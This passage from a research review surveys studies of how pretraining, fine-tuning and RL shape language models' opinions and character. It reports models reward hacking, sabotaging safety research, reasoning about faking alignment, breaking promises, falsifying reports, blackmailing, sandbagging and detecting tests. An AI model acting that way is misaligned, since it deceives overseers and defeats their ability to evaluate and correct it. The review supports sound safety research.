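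When the models wrote out their reasoning first, those that had read about the charter followed it moderately more often before RL, and 256 RL updates reduced this advantage slightly. In their reasoning, these models often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes in phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, but still picked the most profitable ship.

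## Experiments that change the fine-tuning and keep the base model fixed

Experiments with the opposite design fine-tune several copies of the same base model in different ways. Because the copies share their pretraining, any difference in their behaviour must come from the fine-tuning or from chance. Some of these experiments also reward character directly, which none of the experiments on pretraining data did.

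### Stances during SFT and preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions in models' answers during post-training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92.

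The team began with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one with SFT on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and replies. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share was already near its peak 9% of the way through training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

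Each dataset leans the same way as the model fine-tuned on it. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset was compiled to teach political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, SFT on WildChat taught the model to copy that tendency as well as to follow instructions.

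The team then trained the SFT models on two popular datasets of human or AI preferences, using three methods: DPO; SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model; and PPO, which is RL with a learned reward model and a KL penalty. The table shows how many percentage points the share of neutral answers changed after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
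|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal and conclude that SFT generally establishes a model's values. "Minimal" seems too strong for a drop of 24 points, when the largest change they highlight from SFT is 38 points. But preference training did move opinions less, probably because the data contained little information about which opinion to prefer. The team found that in most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took about the same stance and differed in style or length.

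To test this explanation, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the small Llama's support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO didn't change it. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, and PPO lowered support by 2 points.

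So DPO can change opinions a great deal if the preferred and rejected answers express different ones. PPO's failure to do so is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts, as the formula for the penalised optimum predicts. If they are right, the failure doesn't show that reward can't change values, even though PPO is the only one of the three methods that grades the model's own answers.

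### Amplified opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the exact mix of opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They also compared groups by education and by religion. For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which the first group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10%.

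Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then went through five training sequences: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Only the last stage of each sequence used the uneven mix. The measure was how often a model sided with the first group, among the questions on which it sided with either group.

When the training set included paraphrases of the test questions, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers would typically side with Democrats on more than 70% of these questions. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the models' full probabilities instead of counting only the most probable answer. Counting only the most probable answer can itself exaggerate the imbalance, because a model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question would pick it every time. When the models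 reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mix in the data.

The models' opinions shifted in the same direction on questions that the training set didn't cover, but the shift was smaller and there was no amplification.

Training sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the least, which is surprising if RL makes whatever is already common more common. Liu and colleagues suggest that once nearly all the sampled answers to a prompt agree, their rewards differ too little for the model to learn much from GRPO.

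The same property makes GRPO bad at removing an opinion. The team used SFT to produce 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that sided with Democrats 99% of the time. A second round of SFT brought any of them back to an even split when each side supplied between 40% and 60% of the examples. DPO on a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even split. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix of examples brought the most partisan models to an even split.

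The theory of coverage roughly predicts this. If a model gives the Republican answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 samples will include a Republican answer for fewer than 2% of prompts. SFT also has an advantage over RL because it comes first, and later methods start from the model it produced. That advantage has little to do with which method is better at teaching values.

### Traces of an earlier opinion

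Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues took models that ended up siding with Democrats and tried several ways of pushing them towards Republican answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped for models trained in two stages.

| Intervention | Democratic after first stage | Neutral after first stage | Republican after first stage |
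|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that tells the model to give the Republican answer | 14 | 39 | 2 |
| Scaling back the weight changes from the last stage | 1 | 13 | 59 |
| Further fine-tuning on Republican answers | 26 | 29 | 37 |

The 59% is unsurprising, since scaling back the last stage of training partly restores the earlier model. The last row is more informative. The formerly Republican models relearned Republican answers somewhat faster than the others, and after three stages of training the gap was much wider, at 83% against 28% for models that had been Democratic throughout. So the weights kept some trace of the old opinion. But the same models were the hardest to move with a prompt, so the trace isn't simply a suppressed Republican disposition that a prompt can easily bring out.

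Models can also pick up opinions from training data that contain none. Liu and colleagues had partisan "teacher" models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller "student" models on the answers. Students of the more Democratic teachers sided with Democrats more often than students of the more Republican ones, and the same held for education and religion. This happened in every combination of benchmark and student model they tried, including students from other model families. A developer who finds a political leaning after SFT on mathematics may therefore find no political examples in the training data that explain it.

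### Rewarding good character

Both studies measured stated opinions, and neither gave reinforcement learning much opportunity to change a model's general behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI gave it that opportunity in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. A language model then wrote conversations that each test one trait in one of 12 areas, such as health, law or engineering, and listed what a good reply to each should do. In one conversation, the user wants to publish a health claim that the assistant made earlier and that the user can't verify. A good reply retracts the claim and cites nothing that can't be checked.

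The team gave two copies of a model the same amount of RL. One trained only on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. The other trained on the same mix, with 5% of it replaced by conversations about the traits. On new conversations of the same kind, the first copy scored 0.406 and the second scored 0.607.

It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. These included public and internal tests of deception, medical advice and cheating on programming tasks, with formats and graders that the training hadn't used. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses.

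In a narrower version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, but its gain on a general misalignment test was small enough to be chance. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests.

In the most useful control for the question of origins, the team trained another copy on the same 5% of prompts but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions instead of for the traits. On ten representative tests, this copy was not significantly better than the standard model, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The base model, prompts and amount of training were the same, so the reward caused the difference, and few experiments in this field isolate its effect so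 well.

The effect of the trait training is less certain. A model can look better behaved because it refuses more, and the trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases in which neither model refused, and the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It may also have learned to recognise tests. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' traffic, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Some of the larger gains on other tests may therefore depend on prompts that look like tests, or real traffic may contain fewer chances to misbehave.

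The trait-trained model also scored 7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Rewarding truthfulness in conversations wouldn't obviously improve a model's code, so part of the difference between the two models may have come from something other than character.

Models' dispositions may also be less unified than the word "character" suggests. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one test may easily do badly on another.

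### Resistance to later training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by beginning each conversation with a prompt describing a careless medical adviser. The standard model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't just become less responsive to prompts in general.

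They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell, in points out of 100.

| Test | Model without RL | Model with trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Alignment questions | 46 | 7 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 27 | 16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but in the trait-trained one the damage spread much less to other subjects. However, the comparison model had received no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary RL on mathematics and code might have protected it just as well. The experiment shows that a model can be harder to corrupt after RL than before it, but not whether the reward for good traits was the reason.

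OpenAI hasn't published its training data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) attempted an open replication with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They ran 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The beneficial traits improved in areas left out of training, the gains extended to other alignment tests, and the model resisted harmful persona prompts better.

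The effects were much weaker on two other models, from the Nemotron and Inkling families. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Under either explanation, the effect of the same reward depends on what the model had already learned. The positive result also comes from an OpenAI model, so it is weak evidence that the method works on models with a different training history.

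### Sixty characters from one model

Unlike Jagadeesh and colleagues, who chose the traits they wanted, Zhong (2026) used the model's own ratings as the reward in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chatbot, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, its possible feelings, and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to choose a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that number for GRPO. In 30 runs, Zhong told the model that this was a chance to shape itself, and in the other 30, Zhong only asked for a grade.

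All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models produced claims of human feelings, some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one expressed loyalty to the Party, and one produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Another learned to end by praising its own answer as complete and worth full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the identities given by different versions included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

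Within each set of 30, the runs shared the starting model, the prompts, their order and the rule for the reward, so neither pretraining nor any developer's decision explains the differences among them. The differences began with chance in which answers the model sampled. If an unusual answer received a slightly higher grade than the others in its group, it became more common. The same network generated and graded the answers, so its grading standard could change along with them.

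That looks more like RL selecting existing styles than creating new ones. Loyal Party members and guardian angels are familiar characters in text, and those runs seem to have pushed the model further into something it could already write. The word salad fits this explanation less well, because it isn't a character one would expect the model to have learned in pretraining. RL can evidently also push a model out of coherent text altogether. Nobody measured how often the starting model produced each style, so the experiment can't show whether RL selected or created them.

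There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The model has only 2 billion parameters. Earlier post-training had taught it to deny having feelings, and some of what looks like a new character may be that training wearing off. Many of the trained models also said yes to almost any question, so a claim to be conscious may mean only that the model had learned to agree.

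A related experiment removed an identity without specifying a new one. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, the reward penalised two chatbots for describing themselves as language models. Across most runs, Mistral 7B turned into much the same person, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B became a wider range of people, mostly rural and working-class Americans. The reward had no preference between a Catholic immigrant and a farmhand, so the replacement must have come from what each model already found likely. (Both were instruction-tuned models, so that includes their earlier fine-tuning as well as pretraining.)

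### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively when users asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about a fifth of the answers to a set of questions they had selected to show the effect.

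The fine-tuning was supervised, and its examples contained code and no opinions about humanity. The model can't have learned from them what a malicious AI would say about enslaving people, so the content of those answers must come from earlier training. The fine-tuning changed how likely the model was to produce them. Researchers have since identified internal features related to toxic or malicious personas that seem to mediate this change.

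One of the controls supports this reading. Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the user's request to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. In that context the code looked helpful instead of harmful, and the model trained on it learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

A simple calculation shows why the context could matter so much. Suppose a model initially treats a malicious assistant as 1,000 times less likely than a decent one. If a malicious assistant would slip a security hole into half its programs and a decent one into 1%, each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two insecure programs, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user has asked for the hole, both assistants would supply it, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 however many examples follow. Gradient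 descent doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and real models need thousands of examples. But the same logic applies to *Model Spec Midtraining*, where the documents determined what a taste in cheese implied.

### Reward hacking and what follows from it

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that emergent misalignment can also grow out of ordinary-looking reward training. This makes it more worrying for developers than if it needed deliberately bad examples. They chose programming tasks from Anthropic's real training whose tests a model could pass by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a program could exit with a success code before any test could fail.

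The models were first trained on synthetic documents describing these tricks, again with the next-token loss. They then learned to use the tricks reliably during RL. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways that had not been rewarded. They cooperated with malicious users, attempted to sabotage safety research, and reasoned about pretending to share their developers' aims.

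Prediction and reward both contributed to the cheating, as in the flattery example. Training on the documents made cheating likely enough to occur during RL, and the reward then made it routine.

The wording of the training prompt again made a large difference. When the RL prompt told the models that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, they still cheated in over 99% of cases, but their wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Wichers and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in fine-tuning more generally. Models instructed to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave afterwards, without the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced this misconduct either by preventing the cheating or by adding more varied safety training with RLHF.

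The reward was the same with and without the inoculation prompt, and the rate of cheating was nearly the same. This is a problem for any theory in which a model's character follows directly from the behaviour that training reinforced. It also means that how often a developer rewards a bad action is a poor measure of the harm done, because the harm depends largely on what the action implies about the character performing it.

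Sid Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) reproduced the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared only in some cases. The two studies' results may differ because of the tasks, the models' earlier training, or how each group measured misconduct. For now, the evidence suggests that reward hacking raises the risk of wider misconduct but does not always lead to it.

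Jagadeesh and colleagues present their result as the benign counterpart to that of Betley's team, with good behaviour rather than bad spreading from narrow training. The parallel is good but incomplete, because Betley's team used a few thousand examples of one kind, whereas even the health-only version of OpenAI's training rewarded many different traits.

### Latent traits

Many of these effects are large, but we can't infer from them how much the base model contributed, because all the runs being compared started from the same one.

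The two studies of opinions can't fill this gap. Bhatia and colleagues chose not to study pretraining. Liu and colleagues asked their base models the survey questions, but the models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of its content. A base model may well have political leanings, but this kind of test would not detect them.

OpenAI's model already showed the traits before it was rewarded for them. With standard RL alone, it scored 0.406. If that were the share of conversations in which the model behaved well, the rise to 0.607 would mean that the special reward a little more than doubled the odds of good behavior. That change is useful to users, but it doesn't require RL to have created the model's honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues speculate that pretraining teaches personas, a few steps of SFT bring one out shallowly, and RL like theirs entrenches it. On that view,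 a trait can come from pretraining and become reliable through reward.

It is harder to tell whether RL created a rare trait or reinforced one the starting model already had. In each of Zhong's runs, the model wrote 38,400 answers, 16 for each of 2,400 prompts. A character that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have turned up about four times, which gives RL something to reinforce. But the evaluation used only 62 prompts, so it would almost certainly have missed that character in the starting model. To be 95% sure that a trait appears in fewer than one answer in 10,000, researchers have to sample about 30,000 answers without seeing it, and almost nobody tests the starting model that thoroughly before calling a trait new.

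Even then, rarity in the starting model would not prove that fine-tuning created the trait. GPT-4o may rarely have talked about enslaving humanity before the emergent misalignment experiment, but the training examples never mentioned it. By contrast, when fine-tuning on WildChat made a model neutral on immigration, the examples contained neutral answers, so the model could have learned the habit from scratch. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to check what the training examples contained or test a second base model that lacks the trait.

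## Comparisons of training stages in production models

Most of the experiments so far used small models or briefly trained larger ones further. Companies can run a more direct test because they save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage shows how that stage changed a model people use, at full scale and with the real training data.

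Outsiders can rarely compare a production model's training stages, because companies seldom release checkpoints from each stage and may not disclose which stages the model went through. For example, commenters on Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) disagreed about how Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of 2023, was trained. One understood that the training had included some RL, while another cited speculation that it had been only SFT.

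A company usually trains a flagship model once, so nobody knows how much the result of a production comparison would vary if the company repeated the run.

### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with supervised fine-tuning alone, using Gemini's own mixture of examples. They compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

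| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a benchmark for agents | how often the model breaks a constraint to meet a target |
| Alignment dilemmas | how often it makes the wrong decision, and how often it seems aware of being tested |
| Safety prompts | how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it answers harmful ones unsafely |
| Reward hacking | how often it cheats when asked to speed up a program, with a timing script it can't edit |
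| User prompts | how often various behaviours appear in its reasoning and answers to 50,000 random prompts from Google's AI Studio |

The SFT-only and production models scored about the same across these tests, which surprised the researchers. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and they plan to intervene at the SFT stage. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that this could affect real products because the company's safety team works closely with Gemini's developers.

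The researchers warn against applying the result to other companies' models, and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also say that many of the behaviours their automatic graders detected in the user prompts were probably false positives. False positives can make two models look more alike than they are. If one model misbehaves in 1% of answers and another in 2%, but the grader also flags 10% of good answers, the measured rates are 10.9% and 11.8%.

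Commenters also objected that the researchers didn't report scores for the pretrained models alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, despite the title. One commenter suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at using RL for safety. If so, the result doesn't show what RL can do in general. In OpenAI's experiment with rewards for good character, the reward clearly changed behaviour, which suggests that RL can do more than it did in Gemini.

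### Why deleting examples may not remove a trait

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a Google DeepMind follow-up from the same month, reports that when SFT causes a bad habit, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. The paper studies three traits of SFT-only Gemini: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a scenario contrived to tempt it.

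To find the source of these traits, they fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the answers. One version kept Olmo's original answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original ones. With the other teachers, too, the student's rates tended to rise and fall with the teacher's. The base model and prompts were the same in every case, so the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, regardless of which model wrote the answers, and also seemed to depend on the base model.

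The researchers then mixed answers from the two sources. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about the date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts from the Gemini-written set, the doubts hardly changed. The same pattern held for blackmail, using 540 prompts that led to role-play.

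An invented calculation shows how replacing examples could work even if deleting them doesn't. Suppose the model initially gives equal odds to two characters, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't. Each of the 9,266 answers that don't mention a date is 0.1% more likely to come from the doubter, perhaps because of its general style. Together they favour the doubter by about 10,000 to 1, so deleting the other 734 answers makes little difference. Replacing those 734 with answers from the other character, each 2% more likely to come from it than from the doubter, shifts the odds by a factor of two million, to about 200 to 1 against the doubter.

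Google DeepMind considers such an explanation but can't rule out a simpler one: that the remaining data contain milder examples of the trait that the filter misses. For blackmail, the researchers suspect that the student learns a general tendency to role-play and treats the scenario as a story. Blackmail became more common even when they used Gemini's answers to only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data. Gemini or Olmo had refused each of these prompts.

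Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Researchers have mainly found this effect when teacher and student start from the same initial weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights, so Google DeepMind counts its results as evidence against this explanation.

Filtering also did little in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), where teacher models passed a preference for destructive actions to their students. After a keyword filter, the researchers had a language model check the remaining 1,200 records of the teacher's actions. The model removed one, and average transfer rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. That rise means little, because removing the one record moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%, which suggests that the results vary a lot by chance.

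### When prediction passes on what reward taught

The SFT answers in the first Gemini study may also have come from a model that had already been through RL, like the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for R1. If so, the new model could score the same with or without RL of its own, and dispositions that RL had created in the earlier model would be wrongly attributed to pretraining and SFT.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case of this in production. After the company launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

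OpenAI examined its RL runs and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt.

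Some of these outputs seem to have ended up in later training data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Anyone who gave GPT-5.5's base model only SFT would probably have found goblins, and might have concluded that reward had nothing to do with them. (OpenAI didn't train a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so it inferred their effect rather than measuring it.)

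Text from earlier assistants can also reach a model through pretraining, because people post chatbot conversations online. The counts in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) suggest that older pretraining collections contained little of it. The table shows how often two phrases typical of assistants appear per billion tokens in two pretraining collections, the Pile and the more recent Dolma, and in two post-training mixtures.

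| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Post-training mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 and 4,907 |
| "I am a language model" | 0 | 0.03 | 41 and 146 |

Pretraining uses so many more tokens than SFT that the two stages differ less in how often a phrase appears in total than in how often it appears per token. At Dolma's rate, 6 trillion tokens of pretraining would contain "as an AI language model" about 1,700 times, while 4 billion tokens of SFT would contain it between 11,000 and 20,000 times. These counts leave out any assistant text that doesn't use the phrases, and newer web collections probably contain more assistant text. Developers also add assistant text on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining.

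The Gemini comparison shows that these models didn't need their own RL to acquire most of the measured properties, but not that they would have acquired them if nobody had ever used RL. Google DeepMind points out that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher model has it, for instance because of RL. A cleaner test would use SFT answers written by people, or by models whose training involved no RL, either directly or through other models' outputs.

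### Teaching o3 new beliefs about its grader

OpenAI's o3 provides evidence on the other side. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four checkpoints from an RL run in o3's training to see whether RL had made the model more inclined to do whatever it believed its grader would reward. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

Ordinary tests can't easily distinguish a model that tries to please the grader from one that tries to follow the developer's wishes, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model false beliefs in which the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

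The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which the grader and another authority prefer opposite styles of code. In one version, the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model to predict these documents and another copy to predict a reversed set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

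$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a style, such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other authority prefers $\neg f$. If a model uses comprehensions 70% of the time when the grader likes them and 20% when the users do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. For most results, the researchers used log odds instead of percentages so that changes in styles that were already very common or very rare would still be visible.

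The test includes an opposing authority because simpler versions failed. When the documents described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must support the law. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated the description.

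To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

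The researchers trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about promises, but mixed on two other sets the researchers examined closely.

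The promise test also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
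|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents changed the odds that the model broke its promise by a factor of about 2 early in RL and 68 late in RL. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after seeing documents that described the grader as favoring task completion. It mostly stopped doing so after seeing documents that described the grader as favoring honesty, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

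A separate comparison also suggests that reward training can cause this. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, used RL to produce versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheated on programming tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

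The o3 evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of trial and error, and models didn't always recall the documents when they mattered, so a small gap could mean that the model hadn't learned the documents well enough. Training on the documents could also have had other side effects. But Højmark and colleagues found a change during RL that was specific to the grader, and no one has offered a better explanation for it than reward-seeking.

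### What safety training did next

The checkpoints predate o3's safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the same run further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. During the capabilities RL, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the RL included no alignment tasks.

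Training between the late checkpoint and the released model had uneven effects. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Even the large improvement is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming thoughts.

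In one test, the model reasoned more and more about oversight during capabilities RL, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started. Counting only actions would have shown no effect of RL. This may partly explain why the o3 and Gemini results differ, since most of the Gemini tests measured what the models did rather than why.

But Google DeepMind also measured how often its models seemed aware of being tested, and found little difference between the SFT-only and production versions. Gemini's RL may have been less likely to teach such awareness. Or Gemini's SFT examples may have already contained reasoning about being tested, written by models that had learned it from an earlier round of RL. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing who wrote the examples.

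### A coin flip outside the conversation

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared a finished model with its base model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user lets a coin flip decide between two tasks. The task is to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands on heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands on tails. The text stops just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it.

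Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Anthropic had already established the model's task preferences, so the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and tested every pair twice, swapping heads and tails the second time. Across these 50 inputs, the model systematically gave higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Because heads and tails were swapped, a simple bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result.

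This is surprising because post-training mostly teaches a model to write the assistant's replies, and here the model was writing the user's words. Post-training had evidently changed its predictions about an event that the assistant doesn't control. The researchers found that post-trained models still write much like base models in most other text without chat formatting. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file.

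The coin-flip result may be weaker evidence of preferences than it seems. The disliked task in the example is also dangerous, so the model may have learned to steer away from any text that leads to harmful material. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again without chat formatting, it always changed the subject. Testing pairs of harmless tasks, one that the model likes and one that it dislikes, would separate the two explanations.

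The base model may still have preferences for post-training to build on, even though it gives 50%, because a good predictor of text should expect a fair coin to be fair, whatever the person flipping it wants. It might, for example, write a character who would much rather calculate dice odds than poison a city. Post-training clearly added the influence of such a preference on the model's prediction for the coin.

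### Which traits depend on which stage

These studies point to different stages partly because they measured different traits. The case for SFT is strongest for refusals, which are easier than most traits to show in an example conversation. Gemini's SFT-only and production models refused harmless requests at similar rates, and they also answered harmful ones at similar rates.

Conversational character is harder to attribute to one training stage. Results on the user prompts suggest that Gemini's everyday manner is largely in place after SFT, but the goblin case shows that a verbal habit can begin with a reward and then pass to the next model through examples it is trained to imitate. Reward can also have unintended effects on how a model treats people. In OpenAI's test of alignment documents, RL for correct answers improved most conversation scores, but OpenAI didn't check whether the model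 had become better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

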